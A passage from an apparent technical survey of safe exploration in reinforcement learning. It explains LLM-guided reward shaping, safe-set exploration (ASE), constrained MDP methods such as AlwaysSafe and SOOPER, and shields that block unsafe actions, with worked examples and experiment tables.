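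Other researchers get the guidance from a language model, whose training text includes a good deal about how buildings and household tasks work. Two well-known systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, have the language model write code for the reward function and revise it over several rounds. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) objects that these rewards are not differences of a potential, so an error by the language model can change which policy is optimal. It proposes having the language model supply a potential instead, and argues that any system that does otherwise should justify the choice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) extends this approach to models that also process images. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) instead adds the language model's output to the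 agent's observations.

It is still unclear how much the potential's guarantee helps in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a case study of a running humanoid robot, noted that most studies of such potentials used grid worlds or other simple systems. Most successes in robotics came from direct bonuses, which lack this guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy. Suppose a language model wrongly labels the open stairwell as a way down to the storeroom and rates it at 0.90. The robot's first step into the stairwell earns a bonus of 0.081. The optimal policy still avoids the stairwell if the original reward makes falling a bad outcome, but the robot has to fall to learn this.

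### What guidance leaves to chance

A correct potential doesn't prevent the fall either. An ε-greedy agent's random actions don't depend on its Q-values, so shaping doesn't affect them. With ε = 0.1, the risk of a fall is still 2.5% on each visit to the edge of the stairwell. The shaping experiments started with much higher exploration rates. In the eight-room test, ε started at 1.0, which would make the risk 25% per visit. Grzes and Kudenko lowered ε from 0.3 to 0.01 over 100,000 episodes. If one of their agent's eight moves had been fatal at a square it visited once per episode, random exploration alone would have chosen that move about 1,900 times.

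The agent may even step over the edge deliberately. Early in training, all four moves at the doorway to the stairwell have an estimate of zero. The three harmless moves keep the robot in the lobby and earn −0.008 each, so trying them lowers their estimates slightly. The fatal move is then the only one still at zero, so the agent rates it best until higher estimates have spread back from the office door or the robot has fallen.

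The proof by Cipollone and colleagues that their agent ends up with the right policy depends on this kind of risk, because it requires the agent to have a nonzero chance of taking every action in every state. Guidance can reduce the danger by drawing the agent away from the edge, so that it goes there less often, but an agent that must never fall also needs some limit on which actions it may try.

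### Practising where it is safe

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) combine such a limit with guidance towards the goal in an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). They compare it to a tightrope walker who safely learns the same skills on a wire a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers.

ASE uses a different kind of coarse knowledge from a map of rooms. The engineer tells the agent how similar any two state-action pairs are. Take action a in state s and action b in state u, and let c(s′) be the outcome of the second that corresponds to outcome s′ of the first. The engineer supplies c and a number Δ such that

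Σ |T(s,a,s′) − T(u,b,c(s′))| ≤ Δ, summing over all s′.

If Δ is small, what the agent learns from one pair also approximately holds for the other. The agent knows the reward function from the start, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. It does not know the transition probabilities, so it can't tell which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every action is dangerous.

The algorithm maintains a set of safe state-action pairs, within which the agent can remain indefinitely without taking a dangerous action. It also computes an optimistic route to the goal, using the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. If the whole route lies in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent gathers data by trying safe pairs that resemble the pairs on the route not yet known to be safe. Once it has enough data to establish a safe way back from one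 of these uncertain pairs, the algorithm adds that pair to the safe set. The exploration is directed because the agent ignores safe pairs that are irrelevant to the route.

The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- The agent starts with a safe set in which it can get from any state to any other.
- The same holds for the full set of pairs from which a safe return to the starting set is certain.
- Travel within such a set doesn't take too long: from any state, the agent has at least an even chance of reaching any other within a limited number of steps.
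- The agent knows a number τ such that every possible outcome of an action has probability at least τ.
- Whenever the safe set could grow, each new pair on the way back has a counterpart inside the set with Δ at most τ/4.

The fourth assumption lets the agent rule out outcomes it has not seen after enough tries. If τ = 0.1, the chance that a possible outcome never occurs in 100 tries is at most about 1 in 38,000. The fifth lets the agent apply this knowledge to actions it has not tried. It is the most demanding assumption, because someone must supply correct analogies for every return path the agent might need. Roderick and colleagues concede that it may seem stringent, but argue that without it the agent could get stuck with a poor policy forever.

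Under these assumptions, the agent provably has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never taking a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stronger than guaranteeing a small risk at each step, because those risks would add up over a long run. The number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is also provably at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/τ and similar quantities. This bound is not meant to be tight, and it doesn't reflect the benefit of exploring towards the goal.

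For that, the evidence comes from two small simulations. One is a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, which the agent has to jump across. The other is a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, where a bad jump can doom the agent before it lands. All the algorithms had access to the analogies. The table shows how many unsafe states each one entered on average:

| Algorithm | Island grid | Platform game |
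| --- | --- | --- |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| MBIE, which explores towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

ASE builds on MBIE, which directs the agent's exploration but has no safe set. With direction alone, MBIE entered unsafe states about 59 times less often than R-Max on the island grid, but it still entered 85 of them.

Roderick and colleagues also gave R-Max and ε-greedy the same safe set, and tested a version of ASE that expands the set in all directions. None of these entered an unsafe state either, but all took far more poor actions than ASE before they settled on a good policy. So in these tests the safe set prevented accidents, and ASE learned faster because it directed its exploration towards the goal.

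## How can an agent stay within a safety limit from the first episode?

ASE aims to keep its agent from ever taking a dangerous action. Other jobs carry a risk that nobody can remove. In the guarded building, five of the six flags lie behind cameras, so the owners accepted capture on up to a quarter of missions. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard way to state such a limit. It adds to the MDP a cost function C, where C(s,a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s, and a cost budget B. The agent's problem is then to

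maximise E[ Σ R(s,a) ] subject to E[ Σ C(s,a) ] ≤ B

Both sums run over the steps of one episode, and E is the average over all chance events. If capture has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of capture during a mission, and B = 0.25 limits that probability to a quarter.

If costs are kept separate from reward, the engineer doesn't have to guess a setting such as the k in Mason's risk-sensitive learners. The agent also can't make up for harmful behaviour by earning more reward, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* points out. ARL could assure a cost limit only for the trained agent. For the agent to stay within the limit from the first episode, every policy it runs in training must have an expected cost of at most B.

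### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In the guarded building, an agent could have earned more reward within the owners' risk limit by fetching an extra flag on only some of its missions. ARL's search excluded such randomized policies, even though the best policy in a CMDP may need to be randomized.

The usual methods for solving an MDP work backwards from the end, choosing the best action in each state. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, note that this may fail when a safety limit applies to the whole episode. How much of the limit the agent can use in one state depends on how much it uses in others.

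Researchers therefore solve a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. For every step t, state s and action a, the unknown y_t(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in s at step t and takes a. Multiplying these probabilities by the rewards and adding up gives the expected reward. The same sum with costs gives the expected cost, which must not exceed B. Further constraints ensure that the probability of being in a state equals the probability that the agent's previous action led there.

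The policy is then calculated by division. Suppose the robot is in the lobby at step 5 in 80% of all episodes, and is there and steps east in 20% of all episodes. When the robot is in the lobby at step 5, the policy is to step east with probability 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

### How an optimistic learner overspends

The linear program requires the true transition probabilities and costs, but a learning agent has only estimates. OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, counts what happens after each action and puts a confidence interval around every estimate. The intervals for costs shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tries, so halving an interval's width takes four times as many tries.

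Before each episode, OptCMDP computes the best policy assuming the highest rewards, lowest costs and most helpful transitions that the data allow. Optimism about rewards is a common exploration technique because it makes untested actions look attractive, so the agent tries them. Optimism about costs prevents an unlucky early sample from ruling out the best policy, but it also makes untested actions look low-cost. If an action's average cost over a few tries is 0.5, and the confidence interval is ±0.5, OptCMDP plans as if the action's cost were zero.

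Efroni and colleagues set out to keep violations few, not to prevent them. They add up the amount by which each episode's expected cost exceeds the budget, counting episodes below budget as zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, this total is at most of the order of

√(S · N · H⁴ · K)

plus terms that don't grow with K, and ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, N the largest number of states that one action can lead to, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes only double the bound, so the average overspend per episode tends towards zero. The total can still keep growing, and nothing in the bound limits the first few episodes, when the agent knows least.

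Many practical algorithms use a Lagrangian method instead. It subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight when the agent's cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. This takes much less computation, but for their Lagrangian algorithms Efroni and colleagues could bound only a sum in which costs below the limit cancel costs above it. An agent that exceeds the limit by 1 in every odd episode and stays 1 below it in every even one has a total of zero, although it breaks the limit in half of its episodes.

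*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, the total when safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, from hard violation, the total when they cannot. As the paper states, its guarantees concern cumulative violations and do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

### Keeping only what affects the cost

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) keeps the agent from exceeding the cost limit by giving it an abstract model of everything that affects cost. The paper assumes that this model is exact. The agent has to learn the rest, including where the rewards are.

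They argue that experts often have this knowledge, because much of a state's description matters only for the reward. An engineer doesn't need to know what a robot arm will reach for to model how it overheats when it moves too often. Similarly, the stairs on a mobile robot's map are equally dangerous wherever the robot is going.

When a list of variables describes each state, the engineer can choose which to keep by starting with those that directly affect the cost. The engineer then adds every variable that influences the ones already chosen from one step to the next, and repeats this until the list stops growing. If the cost depends only on the action, the list is empty and the abstract model has a single state. If every variable ends up on the list, the abstract model is as large as the original.

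In the guarded building, the choice of abstraction depends on its purpose. The agent's risk of capture and its movements depend on its square, not on the flags it holds, so this procedure would keep the 234 squares and drop the 64 flag combinations. ARL's engineers did the reverse because they also had to check a reward requirement.

Simão and colleagues call a suitable abstraction map φ cost-model-irrelevant. Whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), two equations must hold for every action a and every abstract state s̄′:

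C(s₁,a) = C(s₂,a)

Σ T(s₁,a,s′) = Σ T(s₂,a,s′), summing over all s′ with φ(s′) = s̄′

Merged states must have the same costs and the same chances of moving to each abstract state. The weights in the averages then make no difference, since each average is over equal numbers. An abstract policy therefore has exactly the same expected cost in the ground CMDP as in the abstract one.

A floor plan of rooms fails this test because a step east leads into the stairwell from only two of the lobby's 100 squares. The definition therefore saves space mostly by dropping irrelevant variables, not by merging neighbouring places. Looser definitions allow more merging but introduce some error.

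### One linear program, two policies

An abstract policy computed from this model is safe, but it may collect less reward than it could because it ignores variables that matter for the task. AlwaysSafe therefore plans in both the abstract and ground models. Its linear program includes both ground frequencies y_t(s,a) and abstract frequencies z_t(s̄,a). Each abstract frequency must equal the sum of the ground frequencies of the states that s̄ represents.

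The abstract frequencies must follow the known abstract transition probabilities, and the program uses these frequencies to calculate the cost and compare it with the budget. The ground transitions may take any values within their confidence intervals, and the rewards take their most optimistic values, as in OptCMDP. The solution yields a ground policy from the y values and an abstract policy from the z values.

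A small example from Simão and colleagues shows why the agent needs both. An episode has two steps. Whatever the agent does first, it lands in a common situation with probability p = 0.9 or in a rare one with probability 0.1. It then chooses between a costly action, which costs 1, and a free action. In the common situation only the costly action earns a reward of 1, while in the rare situation only the free action does. The cost budget is 0.1. The abstract model merges the two situations because their costs are the same.

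| Policy | Probability of the costly action, common situation | Probability of the costly action, rare situation | Expected reward | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 0.111 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Abstract | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Optimistic ground policy, taking p to be 0.6 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The optimal policy uses its whole budget in the common situation, where it takes the costly action with probability 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. This earns 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.10, and the free action earns another 0.10 in the rare situation, for a total reward of 0.20. The abstract policy has to treat both situations alike, so it takes the costly action with probability 0.1 in each. It uses a tenth of its budget in the rare situation, where the costly action earns nothing, and its total reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

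Suppose the agent's data are compatible with any p from 0.6 to 1. The agent uses its budget in the common situation, so the optimistic plan assumes p = 0.6, which makes that situation rarer and lowers the expected cost. Under this assumption, the plan seems to allow a probability of 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.167. Because the true p is 0.9, the true cost is 0.9 × 0.167 = 0.15, which is 50% over budget. The policy gets more reward than the optimal one only because it breaks the limit.

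### Testing a policy before running it

AlwaysSafe checks the ground policy before each use. It holds the policy fixed and solves another linear program to find the transition probabilities within the intervals that maximize the policy's expected cost. If this worst-case cost is within the budget, the agent runs the ground policy. Otherwise it runs the abstract policy for that episode and collects more data. In the example, the worst case is p = 1, which gives an expected cost of 0.167. This exceeds the budget, so the ground policy fails the check.

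This simple test has a weakness. The optimal policy often spends the entire budget, so the slightest remaining uncertainty puts its worst case over the limit, and the agent may never get to run it. Simão and colleagues therefore added a search for a more cautious plan. When a ground policy fails, the program plans again with a reduced budget βB, but still tests the result against the full budget B. The factor β starts at 1, and each failure changes it by

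β ← β − α · (worst-case cost − B) / B

where α sets the size of the reduction. With α = 0.5, the budgets in the example are 0.100, 0.067 and 0.061, and they approach 0.060. An implementation needs a small tolerance to stop there, because each round closes only five-sixths of the remaining gap.

With a budget of 0.060, the plan takes the costly action with probability 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10 in the common situation and never in the rare one. Its worst-case cost is 0.10, so it meets the safety limit. Its true cost is 0.09, and its reward is 0.19, compared with 0.18 for the abstract policy. As more data narrow the interval around 0.9, the program can use more of the budget and the policy approaches the optimal one. If the search reduces the budget so far that no policy can meet it, the agent runs the abstract policy.

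### A limit on the average episode

Simão and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy AlwaysSafe runs has an expected cost of at most B, starting with the first episode. The δ allows for the chance that the confidence intervals miss the true transition probabilities. The bound holds for the abstract policy without this allowance, since its cost depends only on the abstract model. Both guarantees assume that the abstract model is exact and that φ is cost-model-irrelevant.

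The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the optimal policy. Simão and colleagues conjecture that an agent that always runs the ground policy would lose only a bounded amount of reward, but they rely on experiments for AlwaysSafe itself.

The theorem also does not rule out a bad episode, because it limits only the average cost across episodes. In the two-situation example, a budget of 0.1 lets the agent take the costly action in one episode out of ten. That rate is acceptable when the cost represents wear on a motor, but not a fall down the stairs.

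A smaller budget B helps, but it has to be very small. If each fall counts as 1 toward the budget, the chance of any fall in 5,000 episodes is at most 5,000 × B. To guarantee at most a 1% chance over all of training, the engineer would have to set B to 0.000002. A budget of zero would forbid falls, provided the agent has some policy with no risk of falling.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a stricter requirement of this kind. Every state the agent enters must satisfy the constraint, under every policy it runs in training. The agent can't meet this requirement by stopping just before it reaches an unsafe state, so each policy has to remain safe indefinitely.

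### Three small tests

Simão and colleagues ran AlwaysSafe on three tasks, 100 times each. They estimated the expected cost of each policy from 1,000 simulations, so the results show whether the agent stayed within the limit on average.

In the simplest task, the agent has six steps and moves among three numbered states. Staying put has no cost and earns no reward. Moving on has a cost of 1 and earns a reward equal to the number of the state the agent leaves. The budget is 3. Costs depend only on the action, so the abstract model has a single state. OptCMDP earned more reward than the best safe policy by exceeding the budget. Every version of AlwaysSafe stayed within budget, but only the one that tightens the budget reached the best safe reward. The versions with the simple test kept using the abstract policy, which can limit how often the agent moves but can't choose the states where moving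 earns the most reward.

Another task was the two-situation example, with p = 0.9 and a budget of 0.1. The optimistic ground policy exceeded the budget when the agent ran it without a test. With the simple test, the agent never switched from the abstract policy. A version that always planned with 90% of the budget switched after about 500 episodes, but it stayed below the best reward because a plan limited to 0.09 can earn at most 0.19. Only the version with adjustable tightening reached the best reward without exceeding the budget.

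In the third task, the agent crosses a 4-by-6 grid beside a cliff. Walking close to the edge has a cost, with a budget of 2 per 15-step episode. OptCMDP exceeded the budget for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never did. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward during learning, because the limit kept it away from the cliff, where the reward was poor. In a short version of the paper, Simão and colleagues report that AlwaysSafe reached optimal performance by the end of training.

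The cliff result provides little evidence about abstraction. The cost depends on both coordinates, so the abstract model was identical to the full one. AlwaysSafe therefore knew every transition probability and cost from the start and had to learn only the rewards, while OptCMDP had to learn everything.

All the tests also used narrower intervals than the theory prescribes, because the cliff task has a wide range of rewards. The 1 − δ guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the versions that run a ground policy. The results still show that the tightening procedure can recover the reward lost by using the abstract policy, at least in tasks with only a few states.

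### A safe guide for a neural network

The linear program soon becomes too large for bigger tasks because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of states. With the guarded building's 14,976 ground states and four moves, there would be about 900 million unknowns for every step of an episode, unless the engineer could rule out most transitions beforehand. Robots with continuous sensor readings don't have a finite list of states.

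Deep reinforcement learning handles such tasks by representing policies and values with neural networks, but it loses the guarantee. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) says it is typically impossible to ensure that a deep learning agent never runs an unsafe policy during training.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, applied the idea behind AlwaysSafe to this setting. They train a safe abstract policy in advance instead of calculating one, using a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. This policy, called the guide, observes only the part of the state that matters for safety. Its training doesn't use any information about the later task, so engineers can reuse it for many tasks.

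A guide that stayed still would be safe but useless, so Yang and colleagues reward the guide for the distance it covers at each step and encourage it to vary its actions, subject to the cost limit. They train it with a Lagrangian method that adjusts the weight on cost automatically.

They prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task under three assumptions. Both tasks must have the same actions, the simulator's budget must be no larger than the real one, and any two real states that look the same to the guide must have the same expected future cost. As written, the last condition must hold for every policy in the real task, and most tasks can't satisfy that. For example, whether a policy that heads straight for the goal hits a hazard depends on where the goal is. But the proof needs the condition only for policies that, like the guide's, ignore the goal.

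The theorem does not cover the student, a separate network that learns the real task. To keep its costs down, the student earns a bonus for actions the guide would be likely to take. The bonus has the same adjustable weight as the cost, so it grows when the student is unsafe and shrinks as the student becomes safe.

The guide can also act in the student's place. Under a rule called control-switch, the student acts until it incurs its first cost in an episode, and the guide acts for the rest of the episode. An alternative, linear-decay, starts with the guide in control and gradually hands over to the student on a fixed schedule.

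Yang and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a simulator where a robot drives to a goal while avoiding dangerous areas and fragile objects. Each unsafe interaction counts as 1 toward the safety limit, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

| Task | Robot | Surroundings | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | Point robot | One hazard; nothing changes between episodes | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | Four hazards and four vases; only the goal moves | 8 |
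| Dynamic | Point robot | Eight hazards and a vase; everything moves | 25 |

In ten runs of each task, the control-switch version stayed within the budget throughout training. The only other method to do so was Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), which relies on an expert that has already learned the real task. At the end of training, EGPO's student was still unsafe without the expert, whereas the control-switch student could act safely alone.

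Two standard algorithms trained from scratch exceeded the safety limit early on, and in the dynamic task they never became safe. Pre-training them on the guide's task didn't solve the problem. This suggests that starting with safe behavior is not enough if the agent can unlearn it while learning to earn a new reward. Linear-decay also failed to keep safety costs low in the semi-dynamic and dynamic tasks.

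In further tests on the static task, the agent was safe when only the guide acted, but the student didn't learn a safe, optimal policy. The student eventually learned one when it acted alone, though it exceeded the safety limit at first. A guide trained without the reward for distance was also safe, but it explored less, and its student needed more training.

Control-switch responds only after a cost has occurred. That works when the budget is 5 and each mistake costs 1, but not if the first mistake is a fall down the stairs. The comparison also leaves out the accidents and practice time from training the guide. Yang and colleagues argue that these become negligible when many tasks share one guide. This is plausible for the practice time, but the accidents are harmless only if they happen in a simulator or a well-protected laboratory.

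### Handing over before the money runs out

Later work has mostly kept the idea of a safe fallback policy, with or without an abstract model. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains why a learner needs one. In early episodes, an agent that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety may find no policy that meets its pessimistic limit, because it knows too little to show that any policy is safe. AlwaysSafe can always calculate a fallback from its abstract model, but an agent without such a model needs someone to supply a safe policy.

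*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the closest successor from 2026, addresses control-switch's late response. Its algorithm, SOOPER, tracks the cost so far in each episode. Before every action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of what the rest of the episode would cost if the agent took that action and then followed the cautious fallback policy. The learner may act only if the total is below the budget; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 5, a cost so far of 2 and no discounting, SOOPER would allow an action with an estimate of 2.5 but not one with an estimate of 3.2, which would bring the total to 5.2.

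The agent practises in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback would have earned, which gives it an incentive to find routes that earn more without triggering the fallback. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain, because better data there may show that more policies are safe.

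Under its assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the safety limit with probability at least 1 − δ. It also has a proven reward guarantee, which AlwaysSafe lacks: SOOPER's total reward shortfall compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks to zero.

The assumptions include known limits on how abruptly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty. In practice, SOOPER gets these estimates from the disagreement among several neural networks, a method the proof doesn't cover. It still stayed within budget throughout training in all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive past three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car kept to the limit during training and ended up with about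 twice the fallback policy's reward.

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in simulations, its algorithm kept violations below 0.4% during training and had none in one setting, while a Lagrangian-type method significantly exceeded the safety limit. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses a teacher policy that intervenes often at first and less as the student improves. It aims to reduce unsafe exploration, a weaker goal than keeping every episode within a limit.

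All of these limits on expected cost still allow an occasional disaster. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* names limits on particular states as an open problem for its approach. AutoSafe, the method in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), works with hard constraints. It builds monitoring and safe intervention into the policy, and it performed well in tests on simulated and real systems. But engineers still have to supply a model of the system's dynamics, and the method so far mainly handles constraints in fairly local, well-structured state spaces.

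## How does a shield use a coarse model to block actions one at a time?

A limit on average cost is too weak when a single fall is unacceptable. Engineers can then add a shield, which checks each action against a safety model as the agent acts and blocks or replaces any that fail the check. ARL also blocks actions, but it holds the agent to one abstract policy that the user chose before training, whereas a shield allows any action that the safety model does not show to be dangerous.

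In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems. Their shield works both during and after learning. To build one, the engineer supplies a safety requirement and an abstraction of the environment.

### A tank that must not overflow

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Every second, the agent chooses whether to open or close the inflow valve. It tries to save heating energy and has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

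A program turns these rules into a safety automaton, which tracks how long ago the valve switched and moves to an error state if the agent breaks a rule. In the abstraction, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres in one second with the valve open, and fall by 0 to 1 litre with it closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about energy.

Combining the two gives a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment chooses how the level changes, within the limits of the abstraction, and the agent chooses a valve setting. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state. To solve the game, an algorithm first removes the error state, then repeatedly removes every state in which every action could lead to a removed state, until no more can be removed. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

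Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the tank holds 98 litres. Closing the valve now would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open could bring the level to 100, so this state is lost. A tank with 96 litres after one second of inflow is also lost, because it could hold 98 a second later. At 94 litres with the valve closed, opening it could lead to that lost state, so the shield blocks "open". The agent is still safe there because it can leave the valve closed. At 93 litres it may open the valve, since three seconds of inflow add at most 6 litres. When the water level is low, the shield prevents the agent from closing an open valve until the tank holds 4 litres.

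A check that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, when it might already be too late to prevent an overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the agent never breaks the requirement as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The guarantee would no longer hold if, for example, the tank gained 3 litres in one second, which the abstraction rules out. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which that action would create a risk that no later choice could remove.

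### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

Engineers can add a post-posed shield to a trained policy. But an agent that trains with the shield in place may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

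Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less each. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from the screen image, but the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up. The agent never broke the shield's two rules about when to surface, and its score did not suffer. The shields were quick to compute because their size depends on the requirement and the abstraction, which leave out most of what the agent has to learn.

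### Cutting a continuous space into cells

A water level can take any value, so the real tank has infinitely many states. The usual solution is to divide the range of levels into cells and treat each as one abstract state. For each cell and action, the engineer works out which cells the action could lead to, starting from any level in the original cell. The shield blocks the action if any of those cells is unsafe or lost.

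Wide cells make the shield block more actions. With one-litre cells, it blocks opening the valve from 94 litres upwards, the true limit for this tank. Suppose instead that the cells are five litres wide and the level is between 85 and 90. After one second of inflow, the level could be just under 92, which is in the cell from 90 to 95. The model doesn't record where in that cell the level is, so in the model the next second could raise it to almost 97, in the top cell, and the third to almost 102. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve from 85 litres upwards. The tank is just as safe, but the agent loses 9 litres of usable range.

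Narrow cells take a lot of computation when the state consists of several numbers. The simulated car moves in an area of 480 by 480 pixels and can point in any direction. If each cell covers 10 by 10 pixels and 7.5 degrees of heading, there are 48 × 48 × 48 = 110,592 cells, and halving every width multiplies this by eight. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided such a grid. Their shield's only input is which sides of the car are less than 60 pixels from a wall. Sixty pixels is enough room because the car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by 7.5 degrees, so even when it heads straight for a wall it needs less than 25 pixels to turn parallel to it.

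Changing coordinates can also reduce the number of cells needed. Suppose a car is approaching a cliff and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres to stop from 20. On a grid of distance and speed, the border between safe and lost states is a curve, and every cell it crosses counts as lost. If the engineer replaces distance with spare distance (the distance to the cliff minus the stopping distance), the border becomes a straight line at zero, which even wide cells can follow exactly.

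If the equations of motion are known, the engineer can prove where an action can lead by calculating bounds that hold for every point in a cell. With only a simulator, the engineer has to try a limited number of starting points. Suppose an action leads to a hazard from 0.1% of the points in a cell. A hundred random tries have about a 90% chance of missing all of these points, and a thousand tries have about a 37% chance. A shield built from such samples can work well in tests, but this doesn't prove it is safe. The engineer would also need information about the points between the samples, such as a limit on how far apart two nearby starting points can end up.

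### When every action carries some risk

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to disaster, however small the chance. In the guarded building, such a shield would block all four doorways that have cameras, so the agent could reach only flag D. In other environments, no policy is completely safe, so the game has no winning region around the start.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. Let r(s,a) be the lowest probability of reaching a hazard that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. Let r*(s) be the value of r(s,a) for the safest action available in s. The shield allows action a if

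δ · r(s,a) ≤ r*(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%, and if the safest has a risk of 30%, the limit is 60%.

The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has a move. But where a risk-free action exists, the rule blocks every risky one, because the limit is a multiple of the lowest risk, which is zero. In the guarded building, the agent can walk from either hall to the goal without passing a camera, so the shield would still close all four camera doorways for any δ above 0, although the owners would accept capture on a quarter of missions.

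The rule is better suited to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Jansen and colleagues first estimated how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. They left the dots out of the shield's model because dots don't affect the danger. In the classic maze, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹², which was still far too many to check at once. They therefore analysed each situation separately, looked only ten steps ahead and ignored ghosts too far away to matter.

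The table shows averages over 300 training episodes. The agent earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each step and 500 for being captured.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
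| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze but did not keep the agent safe. With four ghosts, the agent was caught in almost every game, although its score implies that it had usually collected more than 80 dots first. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded by several ghosts.

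They also tested a fork-lift truck that had to avoid others in a warehouse. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit, where the traffic was heaviest, raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%.

### How small risks add up

Even a shield that looked further ahead would have another problem, because the risk r(s,a) assumes that the agent makes the safest possible choices after the current one. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that keeps making bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability. They considered assuming instead that the agent always makes the worst later choices, but this might leave the agent with no permitted action.

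The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It allows an action if, with the best later choices, the probability of a violation in the next h steps is at most a fixed threshold θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within a small margin of the safest. To keep the computation manageable, the shield has no memory, so it ignores any risk the agent has already taken.

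Suppose θ is 2% and a robot has a 1.5% chance of falling each time it takes a shortcut past the stairwell. The shield allows the shortcut every time. After 50 trips, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example in which no setting of δ works. The agent passes through three places. In each of the first two, it can take a careful action with no immediate risk or a hasty one that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, it cannot avoid a 0.1 risk of failure. The total probability of failure may be at most 0.2.

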